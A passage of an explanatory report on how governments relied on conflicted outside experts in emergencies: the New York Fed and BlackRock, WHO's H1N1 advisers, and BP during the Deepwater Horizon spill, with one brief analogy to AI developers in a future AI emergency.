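The reasons were sensible, but they also show why a rule needs to exist beforehand. Once the official knew about the rescue, keeping the shares looked bad and selling them might have been illegal. The Bank tightened its rules during the crisis. It barred all employees from new investments in certain non-bank companies, and staff on some programmes could not trade related securities until 90 days after the programme ended. Twelve employees disclosed holding securities of a kind the programmes accepted, and the Bank made four of them sell. GAO did not judge whether individual waivers were right, but it warned that a crisis may leave no time to review a conflict before someone has to decide.

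### The Treasury's rules for its contractors

The US Treasury also hired outside firms, to help run its bailout fund, the Troubled Asset Relief Program. In December 2008 GAO urged it to set up a full system for managing their conflicts of interest, and the Treasury issued interim rules the next month. As GAO describes them, contractors had to provide:

- enough information for the Treasury to assess conflicts affecting the firm or its employees, with a detailed written plan for managing the firm's own
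- a certificate that this information was complete and accurate
- notice of any new conflicts, and fresh certificates from time to time.

The New York Fed put similar terms into some high-risk contracts, but it generally let firms rely on their existing company-wide policies. Its ethics officer said that the December 2008 letter to contractors was partly a response to the advice GAO had given the Treasury. The letter was only a request, and most of the 13 firms did not reply in writing. The Treasury's approach gave officials a signed statement they could check and hold the firm to. GAO compared the two sets of rules but not the number of conflicts each one caught.

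### Building skills inside the Bank

The New York Fed became a better-informed buyer while the contracts were still running. Its web pages from August 2009 show that it had an Investment Support Office, where asset specialists and senior managers guided BlackRock and reviewed the contractors' work. It also created a risk management division in mid-2009, and in January 2010 a new compliance team took over inspections from KPMG.

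The New York Fed also learned to do some of the trading itself. It began the mortgage-buying programme with four outside managers because it lacked the systems and staff for a programme of that size. In August 2009 it reduced the number of managers making purchases to one, and in March 2010 its own traders began buying on some days. By July they had handled about $57 billion of the $1.85 trillion in purchases, or 3 per cent, and outside managers had handled the rest.

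The Bank also had more choice about how to sell. In March 2011, after AIG offered to buy the Maiden Lane II assets, the Bank announced that it would sell them competitively, through BlackRock. It sold the last of them in February 2012. The Bank says that when it sold Maiden Lane III's assets that year, it accepted the best bid only if that bid was good value for the public.

These skills did not cover every kind of asset, and in the next crisis the Fed turned to BlackRock again.

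### BlackRock's work in 2020 and 2023

When Covid-19 disrupted financial markets in March 2020, the New York Fed hired BlackRock to run a programme to buy corporate bonds and exchange-traded funds (investment funds whose shares trade like a company's). The New York Fed published its *Terms of Assignment for BlackRock* (2020) within days of announcing the hire, and a full contract in May.

The contract dealt with several of the weaknesses GAO had found. The New York Fed's *Investment Management Agreement* (2020) required BlackRock to act as a fiduciary, with a legal duty to the Bank-managed company that held the bonds. The Bank could hire other managers or replace BlackRock at any time, and BlackRock had to work in a way that made it easy to replace. BlackRock could not delegate investment decisions or pay itself from the programme's accounts. An exhibit to the contract set out procedures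 for information barriers and conflicts of interest.

The fees were lower too. Reuters reported an annual management fee of 0.02 per cent on the first $20 billion, 0.0125 per cent on the next $30 billion and nothing above that, or at most $7.75 million a year. Bloomberg's *BlackRock’s Role as Fed Adviser Confers More ‘Clout’ Than Fees* (2020) put the firm's possible earnings from buying and overseeing corporate debt at up to $40 million a year. The higher figure presumably reflects other charges in the contract. Corporate bonds are easier to manage than Bear Stearns's loans, so the lower rate doesn't prove that the Bank had become better at negotiating.

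BlackRock was also the world's largest issuer of ETFs, so it could have steered the Fed's money into its own funds. It agreed to charge nothing for managing the programme's ETFs and to return the fees it earned on any BlackRock ETFs it bought for the programme. Bloomberg also reported that the contract barred it from trading with other portfolios it controlled.

The campaign group Americans for Financial Reform's *Can BlackRock Benefit from Inside Information from Fed Facilities?* focused on what BlackRock's employees would learn. Employees leaving the Fed's programme had to wait only two weeks before joining another part of the firm, or less if the Bank agreed. Those with confidential information could also discuss general market conditions and investment strategy with colleagues if they revealed nothing from the programme, a condition that would be hard to enforce. The two-week wait also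 seems short compared with the 90-day limit on trading by some of the Bank's own staff in 2008, although that limit applied to personal investments, not job changes.

In 2023 the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures bank deposits and winds up failed banks, hired BlackRock's advisory arm to help sell securities left by Signature Bank (about $27 billion in face value) and Silicon Valley Bank (about $87 billion). The FDIC (2023) announced the hiring on 5 April, and fifteen days later the House Financial Services Committee (2023) wrote to ask for information about the arrangement. By the same point in 2020, the New York Fed had already published the main terms of its own arrangement with BlackRock. The improvement in disclosure seems to have been the New York Fed's own practice, not a general rule for emergency contracts.

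### Why the same firm each time

Critics of this repeated reliance can point to GAO's finding that the New York Fed was more likely to give new work to firms it already employed, because they knew the programmes and had performed well. Each choice may have been reasonable, but every contract also gave the chosen firm experience that its rivals lacked. BlackRock's work for AIG helped it win the Maiden Lane II and III contracts. The firm gained standing as well as fees, and in 2023 National Mortgage News' *FDIC taps BlackRock to manage sale of failed bank assets* mentioned its earlier work for the Fed as background.

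BlackRock also had a stake in the rescues. Its money market funds sold about $12 billion of short-term debt through a separate emergency programme run by the Boston Fed in 2008 and 2009. Other fund managers, including JPMorgan, sold more, so BlackRock was not unusual. In a financial crisis, it may be impossible to find a firm large enough to do the work that has nothing to gain from the response.

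Officials first defended the Bank's use of contractors by saying that a programme often depended on having them in place quickly. The Bank also needed scarce skills, and looked for firms with enough staff and experience to handle very large portfolios. This is a strong argument for hiring BlackRock in 2008, when the alternative was to lend billions against assets that nobody at the Bank could value. It is weaker for later contracts, since the Bank had years to find and prepare other firms before awarding them.

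The Bank also pointed out that by June 2012 it had recovered its loans to all three companies, with interest. In a press release that month, the Bank's president, William Dudley, said he was pleased that the companies had helped to protect the economy and that the Bank had been "fully repaid". The net gains eventually reached about $11.9 billion, including interest, many times what BlackRock had earned.

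But much of the gain came from the recovery in the markets. In the months after the AIG deals, both portfolios were worth less than the Bank was owed, and they regained their value as conditions improved in late 2009 and 2010. The Bank could wait for that recovery, while many private owners could not. BlackRock may have added to the gain through good management, but how much cannot be determined without a similar portfolio under another manager.

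## Expert advice to the World Health Organization in the 2009 flu pandemic

Unlike the New York Fed, which paid firms for the skills it lacked, the World Health Organization (WHO) relied on unpaid scientists. WHO, the health agency of the United Nations, turned to them when a new flu virus, H1N1, appeared in Mexico and the United States in early 2009. Some of them had also worked for companies that made flu drugs and vaccines. WHO kept most of the scientists' names secret until August 2010. By then the virus had proved milder than many experts had feared, and governments were trying to get out of their vaccine contracts.

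### The Emergency Committee and the vaccine advisers

Under the International Health Regulations, which bind almost every country, WHO's Director-General consults an Emergency Committee before declaring an international public health emergency. H1N1 was the first such emergency since the current Regulations took effect in 2007. Harvey Fineberg, then president of the US Institute of Medicine, led an independent review of the response. Its report, WHO's *Implementation of the International Health Regulations (2005)* (2011), describes in detail how the Emergency Committee worked.

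WHO picked 15 members and an adviser for its advisory committee from a standing list of experts, in fields ranging from virology to aviation. The committee first met on 25 April 2009, a day after WHO activated its emergency operations centre, and worked by telephone except for one email discussion. At its meetings, officials from affected countries described their outbreaks, the chair called on members in turn, and the group agreed on its advice. Margaret Chan, the Director-General, made the decisions. The chair, John Mackenzie, told the review that the committee "did not exist outside meetings". It could not call a meeting itself, and it gave its views only when WHO asked.

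A separate advisory body, the Strategic Advisory Group of Experts on Immunization (SAGE), recommended who should get the vaccine first and how many doses they needed. Neither group's terms of reference covered whether companies should make a pandemic vaccine, or when they should stop making the seasonal one to free capacity. Manufacturers settled the question of capacity with their biggest customers.

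### How a declaration could activate vaccine contracts

WHO ranked the threat of a flu pandemic in six phases. Under guidance it published on the day the committee first met, the top phases depended on where the virus was spreading. Phase 5 meant that the virus was spreading between people in two countries of the same WHO region. Phase 6, a full pandemic, meant sustained outbreaks in at least one more country, in a different region. A virus could therefore reach Phase 6 without making many people seriously ill.

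Some governments had signed advance vaccine contracts that took effect when WHO declared Phase 6. A manufacturer with such a contract gained from the declaration however mild the disease was. As the model of a biased adviser implies, a warning is less informative to officials when it comes from someone who gains from a large response.

On 25 April, the committee advised Chan to declare an emergency, and two days later it advised her to move from Phase 3 to Phase 4. On 29 April, Chan consulted only the chair, vice-chair and rapporteur before announcing Phase 5. Many governments wanted WHO to wait before going further, and at its annual assembly in May several pleaded with it not to do so without good evidence of sustained spread elsewhere. By 9 June, 73 countries had reported 26,563 confirmed cases. The committee unanimously advised Phase 6 on 11 June. Chan declared a pandemic that evening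 and said she expected it to be of moderate severity, at least at first.

### Drug-company ties behind the earlier guidance

A year later the BMJ, a British medical journal, and the Bureau of Investigative Journalism, a London newsroom, published a joint investigation, *WHO and the pandemic flu "conspiracies"* (Cohen and Carter, 2010). It was mostly about guidance that WHO had issued long before H1N1 appeared.

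WHO's first pandemic plan, from 1999, stated that its six authors had prepared it with the European Scientific Working Group on Influenza. It did not mention that Roche and other makers of flu drugs paid for all of the group's work. Two of the six authors, René Snacken, then at the Belgian health ministry, and Daniel Lavanchy, then at WHO, had taken part in Roche-sponsored events the year before.

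WHO's 2004 guidelines on vaccines and antiviral drugs in a pandemic were more consequential. Three scientists wrote annexes to them, and all three had ties to Roche, which makes the antiviral oseltamivir (Tamiflu), and to GlaxoSmithKline, which makes the competing drug zanamivir (Relenza).

| Author | Subject of annex | Ties to drug makers | Where the ties came out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fred Hayden | Antiviral drugs | Roche was paying him for lectures and consultancy when he wrote it; GlaxoSmithKline had paid him until 2002 | He confirmed the payments to the reporters |
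| Arnold Monto | Vaccines | Consultancy fees and research support from both companies | He declared them openly from 2000 to 2004 |
| Karl Nicholson | Pandemic influenza | Travel money and fees from both companies; consultancy fees from three others | He declared them in the BMJ and the *Lancet* in 2003 |

All three told the reporters that WHO required people attending its meetings to declare their interests. But WHO published no declarations with the guidelines, so a health minister reading Nicholson's annex could not learn from it about his ties, which were disclosed in the *Lancet*. It is unknown whether WHO told governments privately. When the reporters asked for the declarations, WHO passed the request to Chan's office, which refused it. WHO's 2003 rules had recommended that people with a conflict of interest not take part in the discussions or work affected by it.

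Hayden's annex advised countries that were considering antivirals to stockpile them in advance, because supplies were very limited. Many countries did so.

### Why WHO kept the committee secret

WHO's spokesman, Gregory Hartl, told reporters that anonymity protected the Emergency Committee from outside influence. Mackenzie later defended the anonymity to the Fineberg review. He had advised WHO during the 2003 SARS outbreak and remembered pressure from drug companies, firms selling diagnostic tests and worried governments.

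WHO did not apply this reasoning consistently. It named the members of SAGE and published summaries of their interests, although vaccine makers had at least as much reason to lobby them. David Salisbury, who chaired SAGE, said that journalists had abused its members over decisions on phases and definitions that SAGE played no part in. He thought secrecy made sense for advice on bioterrorism but not on flu.

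The reporters identified three committee members besides Mackenzie. One was Monto, whom GlaxoSmithKline paid $3,000 in speaker's fees in 2009, according to the company's published figures. The other two, John Wood and Masato Tashiro, worked for public bodies and had no personal conflict of interest, though Wood's institute tested vaccines and had to work closely with their makers.

### The Council of Europe's criticism and WHO's reply

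By mid-2010, Britain had spent about £1 billion on drugs and vaccines for the pandemic, according to *Academics and competing interests in H1N1 influenza media reporting*. The BMJ's editorial on the investigation, *Conflicts of interest and pandemic flu*, quoted an estimate by JP Morgan that companies had made $7 billion to $10 billion in profit from the vaccines alone.

The Council of Europe, an intergovernmental human rights organisation separate from the European Union, had begun its own inquiry under Paul Flynn, a British MP. In June its parliamentary assembly passed a resolution, *Handling of the H1N1 pandemic* (2010), accusing WHO and European health authorities of wasting large sums, distorting health priorities and frightening people without cause. The assembly said that WHO had "vastly overestimated" the danger and had been slow to reconsider. It also criticised "grave shortcomings"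 in transparency, which had raised concerns about possible industry influence, but it did not claim to have found any such influence.

The assembly wanted health bodies to publish every expert's declaration of interests and to keep anyone with a conflict out of sensitive decisions. It also suggested a public fund for independent research and advice, perhaps paid for by a compulsory charge on drug companies. Companies pay for much of the research through which people become experts. A ban on conflicted experts would make this reliance on company money a bigger problem, which the fund would address.

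WHO had been answering such charges since December 2009, almost five months after they first appeared in the press. Keiji Fukuda, its senior flu official, told a Council of Europe hearing in January that industry had not improperly influenced its policies. CIDRAP's *BMJ, European group criticize WHO pandemic actions* reported that WHO also said it had appropriate procedures for handling conflicts of interest. After the BMJ article, Chan wrote to the journal's editors denying any such conflict and pointing to the Fineberg review, already under way.

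### Was the advice biased?

The Fineberg review found "no evidence of malfeasance", and no sign that companies had influenced WHO's decisions or tried to. Its members had full access to WHO's internal documents and questioned staff, advisers and drug companies. They also noted that WHO delayed declaring Phase 6 until the spread was undeniable, which is hard to reconcile with a plot to activate contracts early.

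The review had some weaknesses as a test of bias. It emailed the Emergency Committee's members for their views, but only eight of the 15 replied, along with the adviser. None of them had noticed any outside pressure, and some thought the declaration had come too late. But people can't reliably judge their own bias, and a scientist who has worked with a company for years may share its outlook without being pressured. Cohen and Carter also questioned the review's independence, because 13 of its original 29 members were on the list of experts from which WHO had drawn the committee. Mackenzie was one of the 29 but later resigned.

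The evidence that bias affected the 2009 declaration is weak. The strongest evidence of conflicts of interest concerns the 2004 guidelines, particularly Hayden's role. A manufacturer was paying him while he wrote advice that favoured stockpiling the type of product it made. That doesn't prove the advice was biased, but governments could not know that they needed a second opinion.

### Was it wrong on what experts then knew?

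The declaration was correct under WHO's criteria, since H1N1 had clearly spread between regions. It is harder to say whether WHO exaggerated the danger. Among 899 patients admitted to hospital in Mexico up to 1 June 2009, 58 became critically ill and 41 per cent of those died, and the disease hit young people unusually hard. In August, advisers to the US president described a possible scenario of 30,000 to 90,000 American deaths, several times the number in later estimates. The Fineberg review concluded from such evidence that experts had reasonably expected something worse. The August report came too late to justify what the committee did in June, but it shows that well-informed people were still worried when governments had to order vaccine.

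Governments had to order vaccine early because manufacturers could make only enough for a fraction of the world's population, and the first doses were not ready until late September, about 20 weeks after scientists had isolated the virus. Planners also expected each person to need two doses, but one was usually enough. Much of the vaccine surplus therefore came from reasonable caution and some luck.

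WHO's communication was weaker. On 11 May, WHO said on its website that outside Mexico the virus mostly caused very mild illness in healthy people, but it didn't define "mild" or "moderate". Gerd Gigerenzer, a German specialist in risk communication, complained to the BMJ that WHO kept its estimate of two billion likely cases even after the winter in Australia and New Zealand produced far fewer infections than the estimate implied. The review also criticized WHO for never having a consistent, measurable way to describe severity. Governments could also have avoided some of the waste by making contracts depend on severity as well as spread.

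There was stronger reason at the time to doubt the advice to stockpile antivirals. In 1999, outside advisers to the US Food and Drug Administration had voted 13 to 4 against approving zanamivir, on the grounds that it did no better than a placebo in patients who were also taking drugs such as paracetamol. The agency's managers approved it anyway. In Europe, one of the two officials who led the assessment of oseltamivir recalled that its effects were clear but "not very impressive", and that the trials had not shown it prevented serious complications. A government might still have bought antivirals as insurance, since no vaccine would be ready for months, but it should have known how uncertain the benefit was.

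### Did the procedure deserve trust?

The Fineberg review largely agreed with the critics on this. It found that WHO had no sufficiently robust, systematic or open way of handling its advisers' conflicts of interest. Five members of the Emergency Committee and its adviser had declared possible conflicts. WHO had decided that none was serious enough to exclude anyone, and did not publish the relationships or the names until the pandemic was over. The review argued that anonymity might suit a panel that meets for one day, but that this committee served for more than 15 months and the secrecy made WHO look as if it had something to hide.

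WHO did similar damage with its definition of a pandemic. On 4 May 2009, it removed a statement from its website that pandemics caused "enormous numbers of deaths and illness", without announcing the change. The review accepted that the formal guidelines had never made severity a requirement and that staff were correcting an inconsistency, but judged that making the change unannounced had invited suspicion.

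Experts disagreed about how to treat colleagues with conflicts of interest. Nicholson argued that companies or people with ties to them held some of the most relevant knowledge, and that excluding them could deprive WHO of important new information. Barbara Mintzes, a Canadian researcher on drug promotion, proposed consulting such people but keeping them off any committee that makes decisions or writes guidelines. Fineberg told the BMJ that disclosure alone was not enough when experts gave judgements that influenced policy. Mintzes's proposal seems workable for guidelines, which take years to write. It would be harder to apply to an emergency committee that WHO has to assemble within two days, unless WHO checked the people on its list for conflicts beforehand.

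The review's recommendations on advisers kept discussions confidential but opened up almost everything around them:

- WHO should publish members' names, backgrounds and relevant relationships when it proposes to appoint them, and let the public comment during a probationary period.
- It should set clear standards for when a conflict disqualifies someone, and for when it may make an exception to get expertise it needs.
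- It should invite every member to all major deliberations.
- It should appoint an ethics officer.

The review also recommended cutting the phases to perhaps three and measuring severity separately.

### What WHO changed afterwards

WHO began dating and tracking changes to its web pages in May 2009. After the review reported in 2011, WHO's member states urged one another to support all of the review's 15 recommendations, according to WHO's *Role of the IHR in the H1N1 Outbreak and Response*. In 2013 WHO replaced its six pandemic phases with four and advised countries to act on their own risk assessments instead of waiting for a global announcement.

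WHO now names the members of its emergency committees while they are still at work, as it did with the Covid-19 committee in 2020. According to WHO's published accounts of that committee's meetings, an ethics official explained the rules on declaring interests, and WHO asked the members present about conflicts and found none. A statement that no conflicts were found gives the public less information than the list WHO released in August 2010, which described the relationships themselves and let readers judge whether WHO had set the right limits.

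## BP and the US government in the 2010 Gulf oil spill

Some of WHO's advisers had worked for companies that gained from the response to the flu pandemic. In the Gulf of Mexico in 2010, the US government relied on the company whose well had caused the emergency. On 20 April the Deepwater Horizon, a rig drilling the Macondo well for BP, exploded, killing 11 workers. It sank two days later, and oil poured out of the broken pipework 5,000 feet below the surface until BP closed the well on 15 July.

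### Why BP ran the operation

In the United States, the company that causes an oil spill, known as the "responsible party", must by law contain it and limit the harm. *BP's Role*, a page on the website of the drilling industry association IADC, explains that the company normally carries out and pays for the response while the federal government supervises. If a spill seriously threatens public health or welfare, the National Contingency Plan, the federal blueprint for such emergencies, requires the government to "direct" the response, so officials could give BP orders.

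The rule makes the polluter pay and gives the work to the company that knows the well best. But the maximum civil penalty rises with the number of barrels spilled, so BP had a financial interest in low estimates of the flow. BP was the source of the danger and had much of the expertise needed to end it. AI developers might be in the same position in an AI emergency.

The government had no practical alternative to relying on BP. It had no equipment for closing a well at that depth, and the only agency whose job was to understand such wells, the Minerals Management Service (MMS), had at most five people in Houston overseeing BP's engineers. One of them worked more than 80 hours a week and still missed over half of the meetings he was supposed to attend. These details come from *Stopping the Spill* (2010), a draft staff paper from a presidential inquiry, the National Commission on the BP Deepwater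 Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling. The paper draws heavily on interviews with unnamed officials. When senior officials at the Interior Department, which included MMS, asked two MMS employees what they would do if the government took over, both said they would hire a major oil company.

### The first attempts

BP's most reliable option was a relief well, a second well that would meet the first one deep underground and let engineers plug it with cement. BP expected this to take about 100 days. Interior Secretary Ken Salazar insisted that BP drill two relief wells, in case one failed. Meanwhile, BP looked for a faster option.

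BP drafted a detailed procedure for each operation near the well. MMS and Coast Guard officials in Houston helped identify hazards and approved the procedure, senior MMS officials at the joint command in Louisiana approved it again, and a Coast Guard admiral gave the final go-ahead. These officials mainly checked for safety risks and rule violations. MMS staff did not suggest other methods or judge whether BP's would work.

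BP first tried to close the blowout preventer, a 53-foot stack of valves on top of the well. Engineers spent nearly ten days sending hydraulic pressure to the wrong part because the rig's owner, Transocean, had changed the plumbing without properly recording it. BP abandoned the attempt on 5 May.

Two days later BP tried to lower a 98-ton steel dome over the larger of two leaks. Gas and cold seawater formed an icy slush that blocked the dome and made it float. BP had told Interior's leaders that the chance of success was "Medium/High", although Doug Suttles, a senior BP executive, later said that his engineers had put it at 50 per cent at best. Specialists elsewhere in the industry thought slush was very likely to make the dome fail. Nobody in government had examined BP's plan for dealing with it.

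A narrow tube inserted into the broken pipe worked better, collecting about 22,000 barrels in nine days. Oil kept escaping around it.

### How much oil was escaping

The official estimate of the flow rose about sixtyfold between April and August. Another commission staff paper, *The Amount and Fate of the Oil* (2010), traced the sources of the estimates.

| Date in 2010 | Who made the estimate | Data | Barrels of oil a day |
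|---|---|---|---|
| 24 April | Coast Guard and BP | None published; the figure apparently came from BP | Up to 1,000 |
| 27 April | John Amos of SkyTruth, a group that studies satellite images | Area and assumed thickness of the slick | 5,000 to 20,000 |
| 28 April | A government ocean scientist | Speed of the oil leaving the pipe, judged by eye | 5,000 |
| 1 May | Ian MacDonald, Florida State University | Coast Guard map of the slick's size and colour | 26,500 |
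| 13 May | Three university scientists, separately | A 30-second video released by BP | 10,000 to 50,000 |
| 27 May | Flow Rate Technical Group | Video, aerial images and oil collected by the tube | 12,000 to 25,000 |
| 10 June | Flow Rate Technical Group | Pooled judgements of six video analysts | 20,000 to 40,000 |
| 15 June | The Group and the energy secretary's scientists | Earlier data plus pressure readings at the well | 35,000 to 60,000 |
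| 2 August | The same two teams | Accurate pressure readings and a model of the reservoir | 62,000 at first, falling to 53,000 |

The figure of 5,000 came from a one-page document that a scientist at the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) sent without being asked. He assumed a round opening 40 centimetres across, a flow of 15 centimetres a second and a mixture that was half oil:

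π × (0.2 m)² × 0.15 m/s × 86,400 s × ½ ≈ 814 cubic metres, or about 5,100 barrels a day.

His document put the speed at 7 to 30 centimetres a second, which by the same calculation gives 2,400 to 10,200 barrels a day. It also left out the second leak. The scientist called the estimate very rough and had sent it to warn officials that 1,000 was far too low, but the government kept it as the official figure for a month.

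The university scientists had better methods. Steven Wereley, a mechanical engineer at Purdue University, used software that tracks billows in the plume from one video frame to the next. After BP released video of the second leak, he told Congress that the total flow was about 50,000 barrels a day. BP said nobody could measure the flow accurately. Yet on 1 May it had approached the Woods Hole Oceanographic Institution about work at the well that included measuring the flow. BP then cancelled, saying it needed to concentrate on the dome. The Woods Hole team took its measurements on 31 May, using sonar and acoustic sensors, and later calculated a flow of 59,200 barrels a day.

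The government set up the Flow Rate Technical Group on 19 May and invited Wereley to join. The Group's first published range, 12,000 to 25,000 barrels a day, was easy to misread because it was a collection of minimum estimates. Some members had also produced maximums above 50,000, which the Group withheld because it considered them unreliable. According to the U.S. Department of the Interior's *Flow Rate Group Provides Preliminary Best Estimate Of Oil Flowing from BP* (2010), the team that studied the collection tube calculated that at least 11,000 barrels a day were escaping. This showed that the old figure was too low without relying on a model of the plume.

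Estimates based on the slick were bound to miss a lot of oil. McNutt, Camilli and colleagues (2012) concluded in *Review of flow rate estimates of the Deepwater Horizon oil spill* that just over 2 million barrels had stayed in the deep sea. The government's final total was about 4.9 million barrels, including oil that BP collected at the well. A later NOAA-led study found a very similar flow rate from separate chemical measurements.

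Coast Guard officials insisted that the low figures had not affected the clean-up, since they were preparing for a worst case. By early May, BP had put the worst case at 60,000 barrels a day, close to the true flow. But the government never told the public which figure it was using. Commission staff heard that the White House budget office had refused NOAA's request to publish its worst-case models.

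### How the low figures affected the choice of method

The underestimates probably did more harm to the work at the well. BP had predicted that the dome would capture about 85 per cent of the oil, but the ship above it could process only 15,000 barrels a day, perhaps a quarter of what was escaping.

BP next planned a "top kill", pumping heavy drilling mud into the top of the well fast enough to force the oil back down. Paul Tooms, BP's head of engineering, recalled that this was unlikely to work if more than 15,000 barrels a day were flowing. National laboratory engineers had modelled it using the official estimate of 5,000. On the day it began, a BP engineer told a senior official that the limit for success was 13,000. The official replied that the government was about to publish a new estimate with a lower bound of 12,000 to 25,000. BP went ahead, and three attempts between 26 and 28 May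 failed. In two of them, BP also injected pieces of tyre rubber and golf balls.

BP suspected, perhaps wrongly, that the top kill had failed because safety disks in the well's steel lining had collapsed during the blowout, letting the mud escape sideways into the rock. If so, closing the well at the top could force oil out through the same holes and up through the sea floor, where containing it would be nearly impossible. BP had considered fitting a second blowout preventer if the top kill failed, but it and the government now ruled that out and concentrated on collecting the oil. Several government scientists later thought that the flow had been too strong for the mud.

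An accurate estimate in early May might therefore have led to an earlier attempt to cap the well, although engineers also worried about adding weight to a stack that was already leaning. In June, BP was still surprised when equipment able to handle 25,000 barrels a day could not collect all the oil. Its executives said no other suitable ships were available. A senior Coast Guard official disagreed, saying that BP did not consider ships on charter to other companies until the government pushed it to.

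### Steven Chu's scientists

On 10 May President Obama told his energy secretary, Steven Chu, a Nobel Prize-winning physicist, to form a scientific team to work with BP. Chu's advisers included Tom Hunter, head of Sandia National Laboratories, and Richard Garwin, who had helped design the first hydrogen bomb. Only some of the advisers had worked on oil and gas. Staff from three national laboratories had already been helping BP in Houston since early May.

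For several weeks, the government's scientists had little influence. They had to learn deepwater engineering and had no formal place in the chain of command. The laboratory staff worked on the eighteenth floor of BP's headquarters, while the Minerals Management Service (MMS) and the Coast Guard were on the third. One MMS official who spent more than two months there never dealt with the laboratory staff. BP answered the government's questions but volunteered little, so officials had to know what to ask for.

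The government took more control over BP's decisions after the top kill failed. BP's engineers were discussing the results privately on the night of 28 May when Lars Herbst of MMS and Rear Admiral Kevin Cook of the Coast Guard walked in and said they had a right to be there. From then on, BP had to defend its plans to the scientists, who made it prepare for worst cases. On 19 June the Coast Guard ordered BP to submit every containment decision for review before acting. On 8 July Admiral Thad Allen, who led the national response, required BP to get his approval for key steps.

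Chu's team had some good ideas. Garwin suggested collecting oil through side pipes on the blowout preventer, and from mid-June BP used one of them to bring up and burn as much as 10,000 barrels a day. Other requests wasted time. The team had BP fit a pressure gauge inside the loose cap then collecting oil, and scientists at three laboratories tried to interpret its readings, although the gauge was probably clogged and stuck. *The Amount and Fate of the Oil* nevertheless credits those readings for the first accurate official estimate, on 15 June. The two staff papers do not reconcile these accounts.

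Tooms complained that theoretical scientists thought about risk differently from engineers and had slowed the work. The government team was unimpressed by BP's claims that it knew how to manage risk, because its well had just blown out.

### Closing the well

By July BP had built a capping stack, a smaller blowout preventer that could bolt onto the old one and seal the well. On 9 July Allen allowed BP to install it but not to close it, because the well might still be damaged underground.

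A team of government scientists, with help from industry and universities, estimated that about 100,000 barrels would have to leak into the rock before oil reached the sea floor. The government set a limit of 20,000, and the team turned it into rules for a test closure:

- If the pressure stayed below 6,000 pounds per square inch (psi), BP had to reopen the well within six hours.
- Between 6,000 and 7,500 psi, it could keep the well closed for 24 hours.
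- Above 7,500 psi, the test could run for the full 48 hours.

BP closed the stack on 15 July, and the pressure rose to just over 6,600 psi. That afternoon Chu's advisers agreed that oil was leaking into the rock and that BP should reopen the well. BP heard this and called Herbst, who looked at the data and agreed with the company that the well should stay shut overnight. Cook then reminded the other officials that the rules they had set before the test allowed 24 hours.

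Paul Hsieh, a government hydrologist in California, spent the night building a model of the reservoir from a colleague's mobile-phone photograph of the pressure readings. It showed that the amount of oil already lost could explain the low pressure without a large leak. He used a flow rate of 55,000 barrels a day, so the long effort to measure the flow helped here too. BP and Hsieh both presented their explanations the next morning, and the government kept the well closed.

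BP was right about the pressure, but officials had good reason to want an analysis independent of BP. The rules also protected them from their own scientists' mistake, which would have sent oil back into the Gulf. In early August BP pumped mud and cement into the well from above. It finished sealing the well through the first relief well, and Allen declared Macondo effectively dead on 19 September.

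### Engineers from rival companies

BP asked competitors for help early on. One specialist remembered a meeting in early May with at least 35 people, including engineers from Exxon, Shell and ConocoPhillips, where BP openly said it needed all the help it could get. From mid-to-late June, the government consulted these companies more often, sometimes without BP.

The rival firms' most important intervention came on 13 July, about two hours before BP was due to begin the test closure, when Exxon and Shell raised risks that neither BP nor the government had considered. Allen postponed the test for a day while scientists checked with other experts, who judged the risks manageable. The firms gave officials a second opinion from people who understood the equipment as well as BP did.

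The arrangement had weaknesses. Some conference calls had no agenda and more than 30 people talking over one another, and one participant learned only afterwards that he had been speaking to Chu. The same participant rarely saw data that were not already public. BP thought its competitors had a conflict of interest, and some officials discounted the competitors' advice for that reason.

The engineers also worried about being sued. A company that gave advice had little to gain from closing BP's well quickly and might be sued if the advice made the spill worse, so it probably leaned towards caution. In late July, Pat Campbell, whose company owned one of BP's contractors, wrote to BP urging it not to pump mud into the capped well. Tooms said Campbell had privately told BP that he only wanted to limit his company's liability, but commission staff could not confirm this. Congress had addressed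 a similar fear before 2000 by legally protecting the sharing of information about Y2K.

### BP's guilty plea

In November 2012, BP agreed to plead guilty to 14 criminal charges, including 11 of manslaughter and one of obstructing Congress. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *BP Exploration and Production Inc. Agrees to Plead Guilty to Felony Manslaughter*, the company admitted that, through David Rainey, its second-ranking representative at the joint command, it had withheld documents from the House of Representatives and given it false information about the flow rate. It also admitted that Rainey had manipulated internal estimates to support the public figure of 5,000 barrels a day, while BP's engineers were using more sophisticated methods and getting much higher results.

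A judge accepted BP's guilty plea in January 2013 and sentenced the company to pay $4 billion. The U.S. Department of Justice's *BP Exploration and Production Inc. Pleads Guilty, Is Sentenced to Pay Record* reports that BP also had to hire an ethics monitor to help ensure that it would be candid with the government.

Rainey was acquitted in 2015 of lying to investigators. Fox Business' *Ex-BP Executive Found Not Guilty of Lying in Oil Spill* reported that the judge had dismissed the obstruction charge, partly because the defence could not compel members of Congress to testify. It also reported that another judge, in the civil case, had put the spill at about 3.19 million barrels, well below the government's estimate. That total still averages more than 36,000 barrels a day, seven times the figure BP had defended.

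The official estimate of 5,000 barrels a day came from a government scientist, so BP's deception does not explain it. But BP's engineers had evidence that the estimate was wrong, and officials might have abandoned it sooner if they had seen that evidence.

### The commission's findings and BP's account

The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling concluded in its final recommendations, published in January 2011, that neither the industry nor the government had been ready. It accepted that the responsible party should have to contain a spill, but said that the government must be in charge. Officials could not take charge at first because they lacked the knowledge to supervise BP, and oversight became effective only after Chu's team and other government scientists became involved.

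The commission wanted federal agencies to keep permanent expertise in closing wells and measuring flow rather than assemble it during a disaster. It also proposed that companies hand over all the data needed to estimate a spill, and that the government set up a formal way to consult outside engineers. Officials had never resolved rival companies' concerns about liability and confidential information, or doubts about those companies' conflicts of interest.

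The plans that companies filed before drilling were also weak. BP claimed in its plan for the Gulf that its contractors' vessels could recover nearly 500,000 barrels a day, a figure that proved far too high. Only MMS had to approve such plans, and it did not send them to other agencies for review.

BP's executives gave a more favourable account of the response. Suttles said the company's size and large presence in the Gulf had let it work on several methods at once, and commission staff agreed that this effort was extraordinary. Other executives described how crews had rehearsed installing the capping stack on land and examined every bolt they would have to remove. BP also wrote a document for the regulator on the lessons of the spill, which stressed that timely and reliable information had been essential. BP's later guilty plea is a reason to treat that lesson with some scepticism.

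### Equipment for the next blowout

The regulator that replaced MMS soon required companies to show they could get and deploy equipment to contain a deepwater blowout. The commission wanted the regulator to also check that the equipment worked and would fit each well. It also recommended that new wells have sensors showing the pressure and whether the blowout preventer had closed, because engineers at Macondo had spent weeks trying to find out both.

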